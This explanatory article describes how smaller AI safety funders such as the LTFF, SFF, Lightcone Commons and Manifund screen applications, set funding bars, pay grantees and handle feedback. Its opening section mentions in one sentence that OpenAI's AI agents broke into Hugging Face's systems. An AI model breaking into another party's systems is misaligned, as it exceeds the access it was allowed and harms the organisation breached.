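# How smaller AI safety funders evaluate applicants, check grantees and report results

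## Who are the smaller AI safety funders, and what happens to an application?

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the work outside AI companies depends on philanthropic grants, and a few large funders supply most of the money. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has directed more than a billion dollars for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It employs full-time specialists and can make very large grants. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

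Smaller AI safety funders have few staff, often part-time, and typically make small grants. Many of these grants go to individuals and to projects that have barely started, such as six months of living costs for a researcher or the first $25,000 for a pilot. Some of these funders still distribute tens of millions of dollars a year in total.

### The main kinds of small funder

A pooled fund gathers donations from many people, and its fund managers evaluate applications and choose the grants, often alongside another job. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked this way from 2017 to 2026. It was part of EA Funds, which belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports a movement for doing the most good with limited resources. The LTFF made more than 820 grants, averaging about $43,000. They totalled just under $35 million, which is less than Redwood's one grant. The LTFF's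 remit included pandemics and other threats to the long-term future, but in its last years it concentrated on AI.

Zhang (2023) wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that the fund made about 250 grants in 2022, worth about $10 million in total. One participant in the discussion estimated that the fund had around 1.5 full-time staff. Another guessed that Open Philanthropy made a similar number of grants in the same broad area, each ten to twenty times as large.

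The LTFF's managers stepped back in August 2026. They closed the fund instead of passing on its name, because its record reflected the judgement of particular people. The same month, EA Funds launched a separate fund with a full-time team, the Transformative AI Fund. Its grants are usually $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000 (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*). Giving What We Can, which advises donors, declined to apply its evaluation of the LTFF to the new fund because the team and scope had changed (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, another pooled fund, is also closing, after a last round in late 2026.

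The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) serves wealthy donors who want expert advice without hiring staff. It recruits evaluators, called Recommenders, and lets each funder decide how much to rely on each one. In 2025, twelve Recommenders, three of them anonymous, advised a single funder, according to the SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

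Lightcone Commons applies the same method to many funders at once. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, opened the platform in 2026 and had decided the first round's grants by November. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that funders can read the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. On top of their grants, they pay fees of 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. The LTFF's managers arranged to send up to three-quarters of their remaining balance through this platform and to give the rest to the Transformative AI Fund as seed money.

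Manifund operates publicly and lets individuals make funding decisions. Its regranting programme gives each chosen expert a budget ($100,000 or more for the 2025 group) to spend on projects they think worthwhile. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totalling $5.1 million, and explains the reasoning behind them. The average grant was about $15,000, little more than a third of the LTFF's average.

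Individuals also run grant programmes. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs ACX Grants for his readers' charitable and scientific projects. The 2025 grants went to AI safety and to other work, such as asteroid-hunting software and school air purifiers. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Alexander, 2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants of $5,000 to $150,000. Volunteers who knew each subject helped settle the final list, and Manifund handled the money.

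Foundations with their own money do not need many donors or a platform, though they may use a platform. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has been a funder alongside Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process.

Money and applications pass between all these organizations, which makes the field hard to measure. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that its figures are often best guesses and may count some money twice, for example when one funder makes its grants through another. Applicants can benefit from this exchange. Lightcone Commons imported proposals from the LTFF, Manifund and a newer site, Grantmaking.ai, so a researcher who had applied to one of them might be considered by different funders without filling in another form.

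### One application, from form to publication

An independent researcher might ask for $40,000 to fund six months of experiments on whether language models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

The form is usually short. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists four required parts: what the applicant is working on, what the money would do, who is involved, and practical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting them. An early ACX Grants form took about fifteen minutes to fill in.

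Funders then remove the clear rejections and send the remaining applications to someone able to judge them. At Lightcone Commons, a screening team reads and tags each application as it arrives. Alexander's specialists saw only a shortlist. The SFF does much of its sorting through quick "speculation grants". It gives certain people budgets to make these grants, and an applicant who receives one is guaranteed a place in the next full round. More than 95% of the applications that the SFF evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant, so an applicant without one has little chance of a full evaluation.

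If the proposal passes triage, an evaluator reads it closely and may question the researcher, former colleagues or a specialist. Many other people can also see it. Lightcone Commons, for example, shows applications by default to its funders, evaluators and direct grantors (people with a budget to make grants on their own authority), any of whom may consult outsiders. It asks applicants to leave highly sensitive material off the form and have evaluators ask for it in person.

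Much of the evaluation concerns what would happen without the grant. If the researcher would run the same experiments on savings, or another funder would pay for them, the grant's counterfactual impact (the difference it makes compared with what would have happened anyway) is small, however good the research is.

The evaluator also has to decide how much failure to tolerate. Many small funders practise hits-based giving, which means they accept that most grants will achieve little because they expect a few large successes to justify the whole. If one in 25 such projects succeeds and each grant is $40,000, the fund spends $1 million per success, so the policy makes sense only if a typical success is worth more than that. An evaluator using this approach may prefer a small chance of an important discovery to the near-certainty of a minor one, and will not reject an application just because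 its idea is unproven.

A fund may reject a promising proposal because others are better. A fund with $1 million to spend and $4 million of requests, for example, ranks the requests by the good it expects from each dollar and funds them from the top until the money runs out. The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which the fund will make a grant. Grants just above or below the bar are called marginal, and they show what an extra dollar would buy. The bar rises when donations fall. In September 2023, when the LTFF was short of money, Zhang said the fund was holding applications that cleared its old bar but not its current one while it waited for donations and tried to interest other funders.

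Who decides depends on the kind of funder. In a pooled fund, the managers score or vote on the proposal. A Manifund regrantor can approve it alone, and other regrantors may then add money from their own budgets. On Lightcone Commons, the $40,000 might come from several funders who trust different evaluators. A manager who is the researcher's friend, housemate or business partner has a conflict of interest, a tie that could bias the decision. Managers in this position usually recuse themselves, which means they stay out of the discussion and the vote.

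After approving a grant, the funder carries out due diligence before sending any money, checking the grantee's identity, legal eligibility, record and conduct. The grantee's location alone can stop a grant. Lightcone Commons warns applicants in Russia and India that sending money there is close to impossible.

Legal status is a more common problem for someone working alone. Some donors can give only to charitable work, and a private individual is not a charity. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that legally houses a project without charitable status of its own and is responsible for how the project spends its money. Lightcone Commons decides whether an individual's work qualifies as charitable and, if it does, provides the sponsorship itself. The SFF's 2026 rules required a non-profit project to have charitable status or a sponsor before it applied, so the imagined researcher would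 have had to find a sponsor first.

Payment then takes weeks to months. Lightcone Commons aims to announce its recommendations two months after a deadline and to pay within another month. A full SFF round lasts six to eight months, and grantees are paid after the announcement, though a speculation grant usually arrives within a month of approval. A grant can still fall through for ordinary reasons. When Alexander published the 2025 list, two of the 42 winners had not confirmed that they still wanted the money, and he gave them until 1 November to reply.

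Six months later, somebody at the fund may or may not ask whether the researcher has results. A request for more money is a natural occasion to look back at the first grant. ACX Grants supported one reader's policy work in Australia in its first round, in 2021. By 2025 that work had grown into Good Ancestors Australia, which briefs members of parliament on AI risk, and Alexander gave it another $65,000. The fund has no such occasion when a grantee moves on to other work and never reapplies.

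The last stage is publication. The LTFF kept a public database and issued payout reports, which list a set of grants and sometimes give the reasons for each. EA Funds said in its *December 2021* report that the write-ups were shorter because of a growing number of grants and limited time. That report also lists $50,000 for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, which a private funder paid on the LTFF's recommendation. On Lightcone Commons, each funder chooses whether to announce a grant, and evaluators may publish their own rankings. Funders also make what they call anonymous grants, where they withhold the recipient, the purpose or the grant's existence from the public record. Alexander left a few projects off the 2025 list because they were still secret.

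### Why a small grant is expensive to check

Much of this work takes about as long for a small grant as for a large one. Somebody has to read the proposal, speak to a couple of references, consult a specialist and confirm the researcher's legal position. If that takes twenty hours at $100 an hour, it costs $2,000, which is 5% of a $40,000 grant but 0.25% of an $800,000 grant. The 2023 guess of a twentyfold difference would put Open Philanthropy's grants at about that larger size.

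The LTFF had about twelve staff hours for each grant, not twenty, assuming that its 1.5 full-time staff worked 2,000 hours a year each and made 250 grants. That time also had to cover the applications it rejected. In the discussion that Zhang hosted, a participant estimated that one Open Philanthropy field-building team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, which would be 31 to 46 hours a grant. The comparison is rough, because the same participant had first guessed 50 to 100 grants and three or four staff, but both estimates give the larger funder several times as many hours for each grant.

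Reviewing rejected applications also adds to the cost of each grant. ACX Grants turned down 612 applications in 2025 and made 42 grants, which is between fourteen and fifteen rejections per grant. Spending one hour on each rejected application, at $100 an hour, would add nearly $1,500 per grant. Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2% of the money they direct, so they would earn $800 from the researcher's $40,000. At the same hourly rate, that would cover eight hours of work on the researcher's proposal and leave nothing for the time spent reading proposals they did not recommend.

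A fund can respond by checking less, which is sensible up to a point because it would be odd to spend $10,000 checking a $40,000 grant. But a fund that checks less also loses good projects. Alexander said he turned down some ideas he thought were great partly because his team could not examine them closely enough to feel comfortable funding them.

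## How does a small fund decide which applications to support?

A fund that is short of time can have all its managers judge a proposal together, or assign it to one manager and rely mainly on that person's opinion. The LTFF's managers judged proposals together in 2019, but the fund later moved towards relying on one manager for each.

### Votes and meetings at the LTFF

For its April 2019 round, the LTFF listed every application in a spreadsheet with a column for each fund manager and for two advisers. They read the applications mostly on their own and gave each one a number from −5 to +5, positive if they thought the grant was a good idea and negative if they thought it was a bad one. Anyone with a conflict of interest abstained.

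The managers then met several times by video to discuss every application that at least one person thought was a good idea. At each meeting they agreed which applicants to interview and which references to contact, and they discussed the answers at the next meeting. One manager also had many one-to-one conversations with colleagues and applicants. Some of these were about wider disagreements, such as whether a whole line of research could work or how much of the fund's money should go to individuals.

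People changed their votes a good deal along the way. By the end, almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3. Some managers were still unhappy, because the highest totals often went to proposals with broad but lukewarm support. Adding up scores tends to favour such proposals. For example, four votes of +1 total 4, while one vote of +5 and two of −1 total 3. A fund that practises hits-based giving might well prefer the second proposal.

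Halfway through the month, the managers tried another method, in which each suggested how to spend 15% of the budget and how to spend a further 45%. Grants on a manager's 15% list went ahead largely at that manager's discretion unless a colleague vetoed them. The fund then added grants from the 45% lists until the money ran out. The round totaled $923,150, and 15% of that is about $138,000, or roughly three grants of the LTFF's usual size.

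The fund adopted the second method, which added one grant to the list and removed another. The change in voting rule might have made a bigger difference if the managers had not already spent weeks discussing the same applications.

### One main evaluator

In later years, the LTFF by default gave each application to one primary evaluator, with a second manager as a reader. The same team ran the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which takes donations only for AI safety. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a similar arrangement. A "principal investigator" studies the application, writes up its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can then read the application and the write-up and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

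This takes much less time than a series of meetings, but the scores are less independent. In 2019, the managers formed their opinions before hearing their colleagues'. A manager who starts from the investigator's write-up may repeat its mistakes, such as overlooking a rival project or trusting a weak reference. Three similar scores are then weaker evidence than three people reaching the same view separately. Discussion also gave a lone supporter a chance to persuade the others, which is harder to do with a score in a spreadsheet.

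The newer method still favours safe choices, a bias that annoyed some managers in 2019. An application with scores of +5, +1 and +1 averages 2.3 and falls below the ARM Fund's threshold, while one with three scores of +3 passes.

### What the evaluator looks for

The form contains only the applicant's own account, so evaluators look for other evidence, most obviously past work. The ARM Fund favours people who have already done something valuable, preferably in the same area, but it will consider newcomers to AI safety who show promise in other ways.

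Recommendations can weigh heavily in a decision. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) justified one researcher's grant by citing his past work and the support of several people the managers trusted. For Lucius Caviola, who was going to Harvard to study the psychology of effective altruism, the fund cited one academic's good impression of him. It renewed its support for Ought, a research non-profit, largely for the same reasons as in the previous round, and to help Ought find a wider range of funders.

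A funder can get a recommendation from a trusted colleague in one phone call, and it may reveal things that no form would, such as whether the applicant finishes projects. It also favours applicants who already know people the funder trusts. Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone Infrastructure ran in 2023, chose evaluators partly for their connections. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and was a manager of the LTFF, said in *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* that he looked for people with good general reasoning whose networks included applicants or their references. An applicant outside those networks has to depend more on published work.

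Evaluators also ask what the applicant wants to achieve. Effective Altruism Grants, an earlier programme for individuals, gave more weight to whether applicants shared its values than to how well they had defined their projects, because grantees would inevitably make many decisions alone. It kept its forms short because a long application would have taken more effort than such small grants justified. But *Effective Altruism Grants project update* acknowledges that the short forms disadvantaged projects that were hard to describe briefly.

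A project needs a theory of change, an account of how the work would lead to the intended result. For example, an applicant who wants to build a test for deceptive behaviour in language models should be able to say who would use the test and what they would do differently. The ARM Fund sometimes accepts a vaguer theory of change if the project looks good enough. It also considers how much more money the applicant could use well, because a researcher who does good work with $100,000 might not know what to do with several million.

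Some grants are worth making partly for what the funder will learn. The LTFF was the first funder of Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of public communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. Its managers wanted to learn whether videos could work. They now count the grant among their better ones and have continued to support Miles, whose work has reached hundreds of thousands of new people.

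The scores go below zero because a grant can also do harm. An investor in a start-up can usually lose no more than the investment, but a safety grant might speed up AI development or help a company present a dangerous system as safe. The ARM Fund tries to reject projects with a high enough chance of serious harm, even if they might do a lot of good.

Not every application gets this much attention. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that, from January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those that passed the first sift. These rates imply that the fund rejected about a quarter of applications at the first sift. ACX Grants accepted about 6% of applications in 2025.

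### How the funding bar works

The table below ranks six invented projects by expected value per dollar, to show how the threshold for funding changes with the budget. The "points" measure progress towards the fund's goals, after allowing for the chance of failure.

| Project | Cost | Expected value (points) | Points per $1,000 | With $140,000 | With $300,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Briefings for legislators | $30,000 | 300 | 10 | Funded | Funded |
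| Six months of safety research | $50,000 | 400 | 8 | Funded | Funded |
| A test for deceptive models | $60,000 | 360 | 6 | Funded | Funded |
| Two years of a doctorate | $100,000 | 500 | 5 | Rejected | Funded |
| A regional training group | $60,000 | 240 | 4 | Rejected | Funded |
| A book on AI law | $40,000 | 120 | 3 | Rejected | Rejected |

With $140,000, the fund can pay for the first three projects, and its bar is 6 points per $1,000. With $300,000, it can pay for five, and the bar falls to 4. The doctorate has the highest expected value of all the projects, but the fund rejects it at the $140,000 budget because it offers less expected value per dollar.

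A donor deciding whether to give to the richer fund should look at the bottom of the table, because the next $40,000 would go to the book. The book produces 3 points per $1,000, compared with an average of 6 for the fund's five grants.

A fund's bar depends on its budget, so a fund that does not know how much money it will have does not know where its bar should be. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was so unsure of its future income that it put about 40% of the grants above its bar on hold, starting with the lowest-ranked, according to its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023). Lightspeed Grants had a similar problem that year. It received about 600 requests, whose default amounts totaled around $150 million. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of grants that would have cleared the bar he had used at other funds, but Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, according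 to an announcement by the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Many large donors to AI safety hold wealth tied to AI companies, so their budgets rise and fall with the price of those companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter thought this was more likely than the 10% chance the AI model Claude had given them. A fund that took the risk seriously might hold some money back for a time when other donors had less. But according to another comment, safety funding might be worth much less in that world, which would be a reason to spend it now.

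Some large funders set a numerical bar for grants. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an example from Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing teams, which expect each dollar to produce at least 1,000 units of benefit. The organisation lowered this bar from about 2,000 as it increased its giving. At the new level, it would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing a costly American shipping law ten years early. This calculation is possible only because economists can estimate what the law costs. A small safety fund rarely has a comparable figure for the value of, say, a better test for deception, so its managers use scores from −5 to +5 and their own sense of what has cleared the bar before.

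### Projects close to the bar

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published disguised versions of real applications in August 2023, November 2023 and 2024 to try to show donors where its bar for funding was. The 2024 list contains nine projects that the fund's managers had narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected in the previous six months. To protect applicants, the fund changed the names in this list and did not mark which projects got the money.

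The requests range from $6,000 to $175,000, with a median of $50,000. The smallest would pay a programmer with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable code. The largest would fund three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. Others include $60,000 for six months of research on deception in language models, $25,000 to finish a book on international law and AI, and $50,000 for a year of community-building in Southeast Asia. Two projects concern biological threats.

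If all nine were close to the same bar, their costs show roughly how much good the managers expected from each. The doctorate costs 29 times as much as the weekend project, so the managers would have had to expect about 29 times as much good from it. How much each person asks to be paid also matters. The deception researcher asked for $10,000 a month, while three people building a test of whether language models pursue goals asked for about $7,200 a month each, and the doctoral student asked for less than $5,000.

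Most of the applicants look strong on paper. The deception researcher had published at major machine-learning conferences and had expanded a volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150. The Southeast Asian group had grown from 20 members to over 250 and reported 85% satisfaction with its workshops. These achievements show energy and competence, but an evaluator would still have to guess whether anyone's work had made AI safer.

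The list was also a fundraising appeal meant to show donors what the LTFF could do with more money, so the fund had a reason to describe the projects attractively. Readers could not look up the real applicants or see the managers' doubts about them. The list is good evidence of the kind of work that came close to the funding bar, but weaker evidence of its quality.

### Lightcone Commons: ranking projects and people

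Funders in Lightcone Commons do not have to agree, so there is no single standard that every application must meet. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) asks each evaluator to imagine being the only funder in the round, list the projects in the order they should receive money, and say how much each should get before the next one becomes a better use of the money.

Funders can make the same kind of list, but theirs can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might give the first $500,000 according to Alice's list, divide the next $500,000 between Alice's list and Bob's, and pay for a favourite project directly. Funders can see where their money would go under different choices and change their minds until the round closes. Once everyone has approved the final allocation, funders have two months to pay, and the platform bans any who don't.

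Suppose one funder is giving away $3 million and another $1 million, and both think a project should get $100,000. They split the grant in proportion to their budgets, paying $75,000 and $25,000. If the richer funder thinks the project should get $150,000, it pays the last $50,000 alone. According to Lightcone Commons, without a rule like this each funder has a reason to wait and hope that somebody else pays first. Funders could still understate their interest in a project to pay less, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is one of the platform's evaluators, thinks the others would notice (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026).

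Nobody on the platform can veto a grant that another funder wants to make. This helps unusual projects, which need only one enthusiastic funder rather than a committee's approval. But a project can also go ahead when most evaluators think it is harmful, although they can say so in comments that the funder may read. By contrast, the LTFF's 2019 method allowed a veto, and a few strongly negative scores could block an application at the ARM Fund.

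Funders who follow an evaluator still have to decide whose judgment to trust. Habryka suggests that a funder who does not already trust anyone on the platform spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates, and that one who wants to choose projects directly spend about fifty. A donor who cannot tell whether a research proposal is sound may find it easier to tell whether an evaluator reasons well, but evaluators who write persuasively are not always good at judging grants.

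Before the first round, Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it. Moskovitz was expected to give about $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and the LTFF and the ARM Fund about $2 million each. The funders have since settled the grants, and the platform has published a report on the round.

The platform charges its 5% fee even when a funder handles the payments itself, though large funders get a discount. On a $20 million round, the full fee would bring the platform $600,000 and the evaluators up to $400,000, or up to about $57,000 each if the seven evaluators Habryka named at the launch shared it equally. Lightspeed paid each of its five evaluators a flat $20,000.

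Paying evaluators a percentage gives them a reason to spend time on large grants. Recommending $400,000 for an established organisation earns ten times as much as recommending $40,000 for an individual, and may take no longer. Yet Habryka believes that many of the most effective grants are small. The platform partly offsets this incentive through its direct grantors. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the project later wins money in a full round, the $10,000 goes back into that grantor's budget, so grantors who back good small projects early can keep funding more of them.

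Donors can also attract applications on a subject that interests them. Ought sponsors a fund for work on how people form accurate beliefs, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* says that applicants' proposals will also enter the general round.

### Researchers or full-time grantmakers?

The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team, but Lightcone Commons relies mostly on people with other jobs, such as the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, and the chief strategy officer of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Lightcone Commons also has professional grantmakers, including Caleb Parikh, who headed the LTFF.

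The case for people with other jobs is that they know the subject and would not give up their own work to read applications. Mowshowitz thinks his judgement is useful to funders because he spends most of his time trying to understand AI and explain it. He also worries that large organisations that distribute other people's money tend to be bureaucratic and cautious and to make the same mistakes as one another. (He is hardly neutral, since the platform pays him.)

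But the evaluators have little time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected them to spend about 30 hours each on its 2026 round, which had more than 200 applications even after the first filter. Mowshowitz has regularly spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time in 2026. He already knew many of the applicants, but he found it impossible to keep so many applications in mind and thought the process was breaking down.

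Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field, and Mowshowitz plans to do so. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, requires every evaluator to skim every application and has usually assigned at least one person to investigate each. On Lightcone Commons, an application outside every evaluator's field may get no close reading. Full-time staff could be told to read it, though they might need a specialist's help to understand it.

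A small fund can make the decision easier by judging finished work. Max Harms runs a small fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced a second set of prizes, which brought the total to $75,000 for about two dozen researchers. Harms could read their results before deciding, rather than predict whether they would get any. He still had to decide which results mattered, and he said the awards reflected only his own perspective. He passed over some of the field's best-known thinkers because he preferred to reward active, less established researchers. Prizes come too late for someone who needs money to start, however, and Harms also plans to make small grants through Lightcone Commons.

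### Software and language models

Some useful software, such as Manifund's *Trace*, only gathers information. *Trace* compiles records of AI safety grants from public sources, so an evaluator can check whether an applicant has been funded before and by whom. A past grant shows that another funder once thought the applicant worth funding, but the evaluator still has to find out what the grant achieved.

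Manifund has also built Manival, which uses a language model to score proposals. Users can choose between configurations that judge proposals differently. One person tried it on an applicant they knew and was surprised by the low score. Under one configuration, the tool had taken off points because it found no information about the team's background, although the application contained plenty. A single test cannot give an error rate, but an evaluator who used the score to decide which applications to read would have skipped this one and missed the mistake.

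The Survival and Flourishing Fund used AI in several ways in 2026. One tool checked evaluators' notes for seven features that had made earlier notes useful and suggested improvements. Mowshowitz found the new tools very helpful, and they improved during the round, but they did not save enough time to make up for the rise in applications.

Lightcone Commons gives evaluators a generous language-model allowance and some tools of its own, and lets them decide how to use both. Each application they see already has several one-to-five-star ratings from the platform's staff and a score from Pangram, which detects AI-written text. The Pangram score may help evaluators spot proposals that applicants put little thought into. It could also mislead them, because a good researcher who writes English badly may have asked a language model for help. The star ratings carry the same risk as the ARM Fund's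 write-ups, because an evaluator with hundreds of applications may start with the ones the staff liked.

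## Why do small funds answer slowly, and what feedback do applicants get?

Applicants wait because an evaluator with hundreds of applications has to leave most of them for later. At the LTFF, the workload grew much faster than the staff. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million, while most of its managers still had other jobs.

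The Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) managers generally gave it between 3 and 10 hours a week. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF and several other funds, had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. The LTFF's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, though this figure was unstable. The two numbers cover different periods, but the large gap suggests that most people heard fairly soon and a few waited a very long time. For example, nine replies after 29 days and one after 279 have a median of 29 and a mean of 54.

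### How the queue grew

A rough calculation illustrates how little time the managers had. If 878 applications arrive in a year and each stays open for 54 days, about 130 are open at any moment. One manager once put the LTFF's pipeline at more than 100. Six managers each working six hours a week have 1,872 hours a year, or about two hours per application. The 2023 estimate of 1.5 full-time staff would give 3.4 hours.

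Two hours of evaluation may be enough for many applications. Linchuan Zhang, who joined the LTFF as a guest manager in 2022, argued that clearly good and clearly bad proposals need little study. Most close calls are only slightly above or below the bar, so getting them wrong does little damage. More time helps when a project could be very good or very harmful and further investigation could show which.

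Even a slight shortage of managers' time creates a growing backlog. The LTFF received around 90 applications a month in early 2023, up from 35 a month in late 2021. If its managers could finish only 80 a month, they would be 120 behind after a year.

Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair in February 2021, had persuaded the LTFF to accept applications at any time instead of in three rounds a year, which brought in many of these applications. She still thinks the change gave the fund good grants that other funders would have missed. But managers with other jobs had been able to plan around three busy periods a year. With rolling applications, they had to track a separate deadline for each applicant, and they could always put off a difficult case for another week. None of them had a boss at the fund to enforce deadlines, and they missed deadlines despite automatic reminders.

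Bergal became a bottleneck. By 2023, most applications went to only one manager, and Bergal gave the second opinion. She also assigned the work and tracked the deadlines. If each second opinion took fifteen minutes, 878 of them would take more than four hours a week, more than some managers spent on the fund in total.

Managers also kept leaving, usually to concentrate on their main jobs. Between June 2020 and mid-2023, two long-standing managers left, and three others joined as permanent managers and then left. Each departure meant the fund lost an experienced evaluator. It also gave the chair more to check, because Bergal found that she spent more time on each application when the evaluator was newer. Applications rose further after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded similar work, collapsed in November 2022.

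### What a late answer costs

The LTFF promised on its website to reply within eight weeks, and typically within four. The promise was still there in 2023, when managers knew they were missing that target. On the application form, the fund warned people with urgent requests that it might not answer in time. Bergal later decided this warning was too weak and told such applicants to try other funders as well.

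A shortage of money made some delays longer. In early July 2023 the fund had about $993,000 in reserve and had been spending about $1 million a month. It put about 40% of the grants above its bar on hold, which let it keep paying for the best ones, but some applicants did not know about the hold. One person who had applied at the end of April emailed twice over four months and got no answer until they complained in a public discussion, after which the fund apologised. Such an applicant cannot tell whether the fund likes the project and is waiting for donations or has lost the email.

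Uncertainty can be worse than delay, according to *Uncommon career advice*, an essay by someone who had shut down AISS, an organisation that supported AI safety researchers. The writer would prefer a funder that promises an answer in 90 days and gives it in 85 to one that promises 30 and takes 35. A published median is little help, because an applicant who has waited longer than that cannot tell whether the answer will come tomorrow or in another month. The writer ran out of money while waiting for one decision, and realised that even a yes would have kept them going only until that grant ran out.

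Several other people, including some past grantees, told this writer that they had given up on applying. They got in touch because AISS had closed, so their stories don't show how common the problem was. In 2023, Parikh and Zhang agreed that the LTFF should give applicants more accurate expectations, but doubted that this would have increased the fund's impact by more than 10%. Their estimate depends on how many good applicants had quietly stopped applying, which is hard to judge from a fund's records.

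Grantees can also wait a long time for their money after being approved. Ross (2019) took over Effective Altruism Grants in December 2018. For the previous year and a half, various staff members had run it alongside other work, and they had sometimes promised grants verbally without fully recording them. At least one person waited about a year for the money, and the delays caused some recipients financial or career difficulties. By late 2019 the programme usually paid within a month.

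Some delay is normal even at a fund that keeps good records. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reproduces figures that appear to come from the EA Infrastructure Fund, the LTFF's sister fund. The median was 27 days for a reply, but 57 days for the grants the fund paid.

### Why rejections often come without reasons

The LTFF usually rejected applicants without explaining why. In March 2024 it told the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, that it had too many applications to offer any feedback.

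In 2023, the LTFF received about 911 applications and funded 196, according to figures Zhang gave in the discussion below *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, an essay by the founder of a national effective altruism group. The other 715 or so include some that applicants withdrew and some unrelated to the fund's work. An hour of feedback on each would take about 715 hours, more than a third of the 1,872 hours in the illustration above.

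The essay quotes Zhang's argument that time spent on feedback would do more good elsewhere. Brief comments seldom improve anyone's plans, and applicants may take a funder's passing remark too seriously because the funder has the money. Even a long series of calls rarely turns a rejected project into an excellent one.

The reasons for a rejection can also be hard to put politely. Zhang said that when the LTFF seriously considered a project and turned it down, the managers usually doubted that the applicant was the right person to do it. Wording this without insulting the applicant takes time, and an angry applicant can make trouble for a funder. Zhang once wrote fairly detailed feedback for an applicant but was persuaded not to send it, and later thought that was probably the right decision.

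Another grantmaker said instead that applications are usually rejected because the project would not do enough good for the long-term future even if it went well. An applicant who hears only "no" cannot tell whether the project needs a different person or more experience, or whether to propose a different project.

The essay says that silence seems disrespectful to people who have spent days on a proposal, and that it drives some of them out of the field. It mainly criticizes the EA Infrastructure Fund, which gave one sentence of feedback if an applicant asked and otherwise none. One commenter replied that the essay listed why feedback is pleasant to get without estimating how much good it does or how large its downsides are.

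Unexplained rejections can also mislead people who never applied. *Uncommon career advice* describes a fund that rejects a project because a better version might come along. Someone planning a better version hears about the rejection, assumes that funders dislike the idea, and gives up.

A funder can avoid some of this with very little effort. The Survival and Flourishing Fund once told the commenter who criticised the essay that their application did not rank high enough among the rejected ones to get detailed comments. The fund had already ranked the applications, so giving this feedback took no extra work. The commenter dropped the project in that form and still thinks that was right. The fund also passes on anonymous comments from its evaluators and lets applicants ask one round of questions about them.

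*David Kristoffersson's quick takes* suggests that funders score every application against a list of common strengths and weaknesses and publish the totals. If this took two minutes per application, the LTFF could have scored its 715 unfunded applications in about 24 hours of work. Applicants could use the totals to see what to check before applying, though not to learn what went wrong with their own application. Even publishing an acceptance rate helps. One person considering the LTFF had guessed the chance of success was a tenth of what Zhang's figures suggested.

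Publishing reasons for individual rejections is riskier. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* gives several of the LTFF's objections, including that public criticism could discourage good applicants and that other funders might copy a highly subjective judgement. A private rank or ticked box avoids most of these problems. Zhang's argument about time also mostly doesn't apply to them, since it is strongest against long, individual explanations.

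### Reply times in 2025 and 2026

Most funders now tell applicants roughly when to expect an answer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), for example, invites proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Astralis runs the programme with another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, and expects most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Astralis aims to reply within four weeks and decide within eight.

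The Survival and Flourishing Fund has separate timetables for its quick speculation grants and its full round. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* says applicants will hear about a speculation grant no later than two weeks after the round's deadline. A decision may come within a week of the request, according to the grants directory Granted AI, but applicants cannot count on that. The fund planned to announce the recommendations from its full rounds throughout the autumn.

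| Funder | Expected reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
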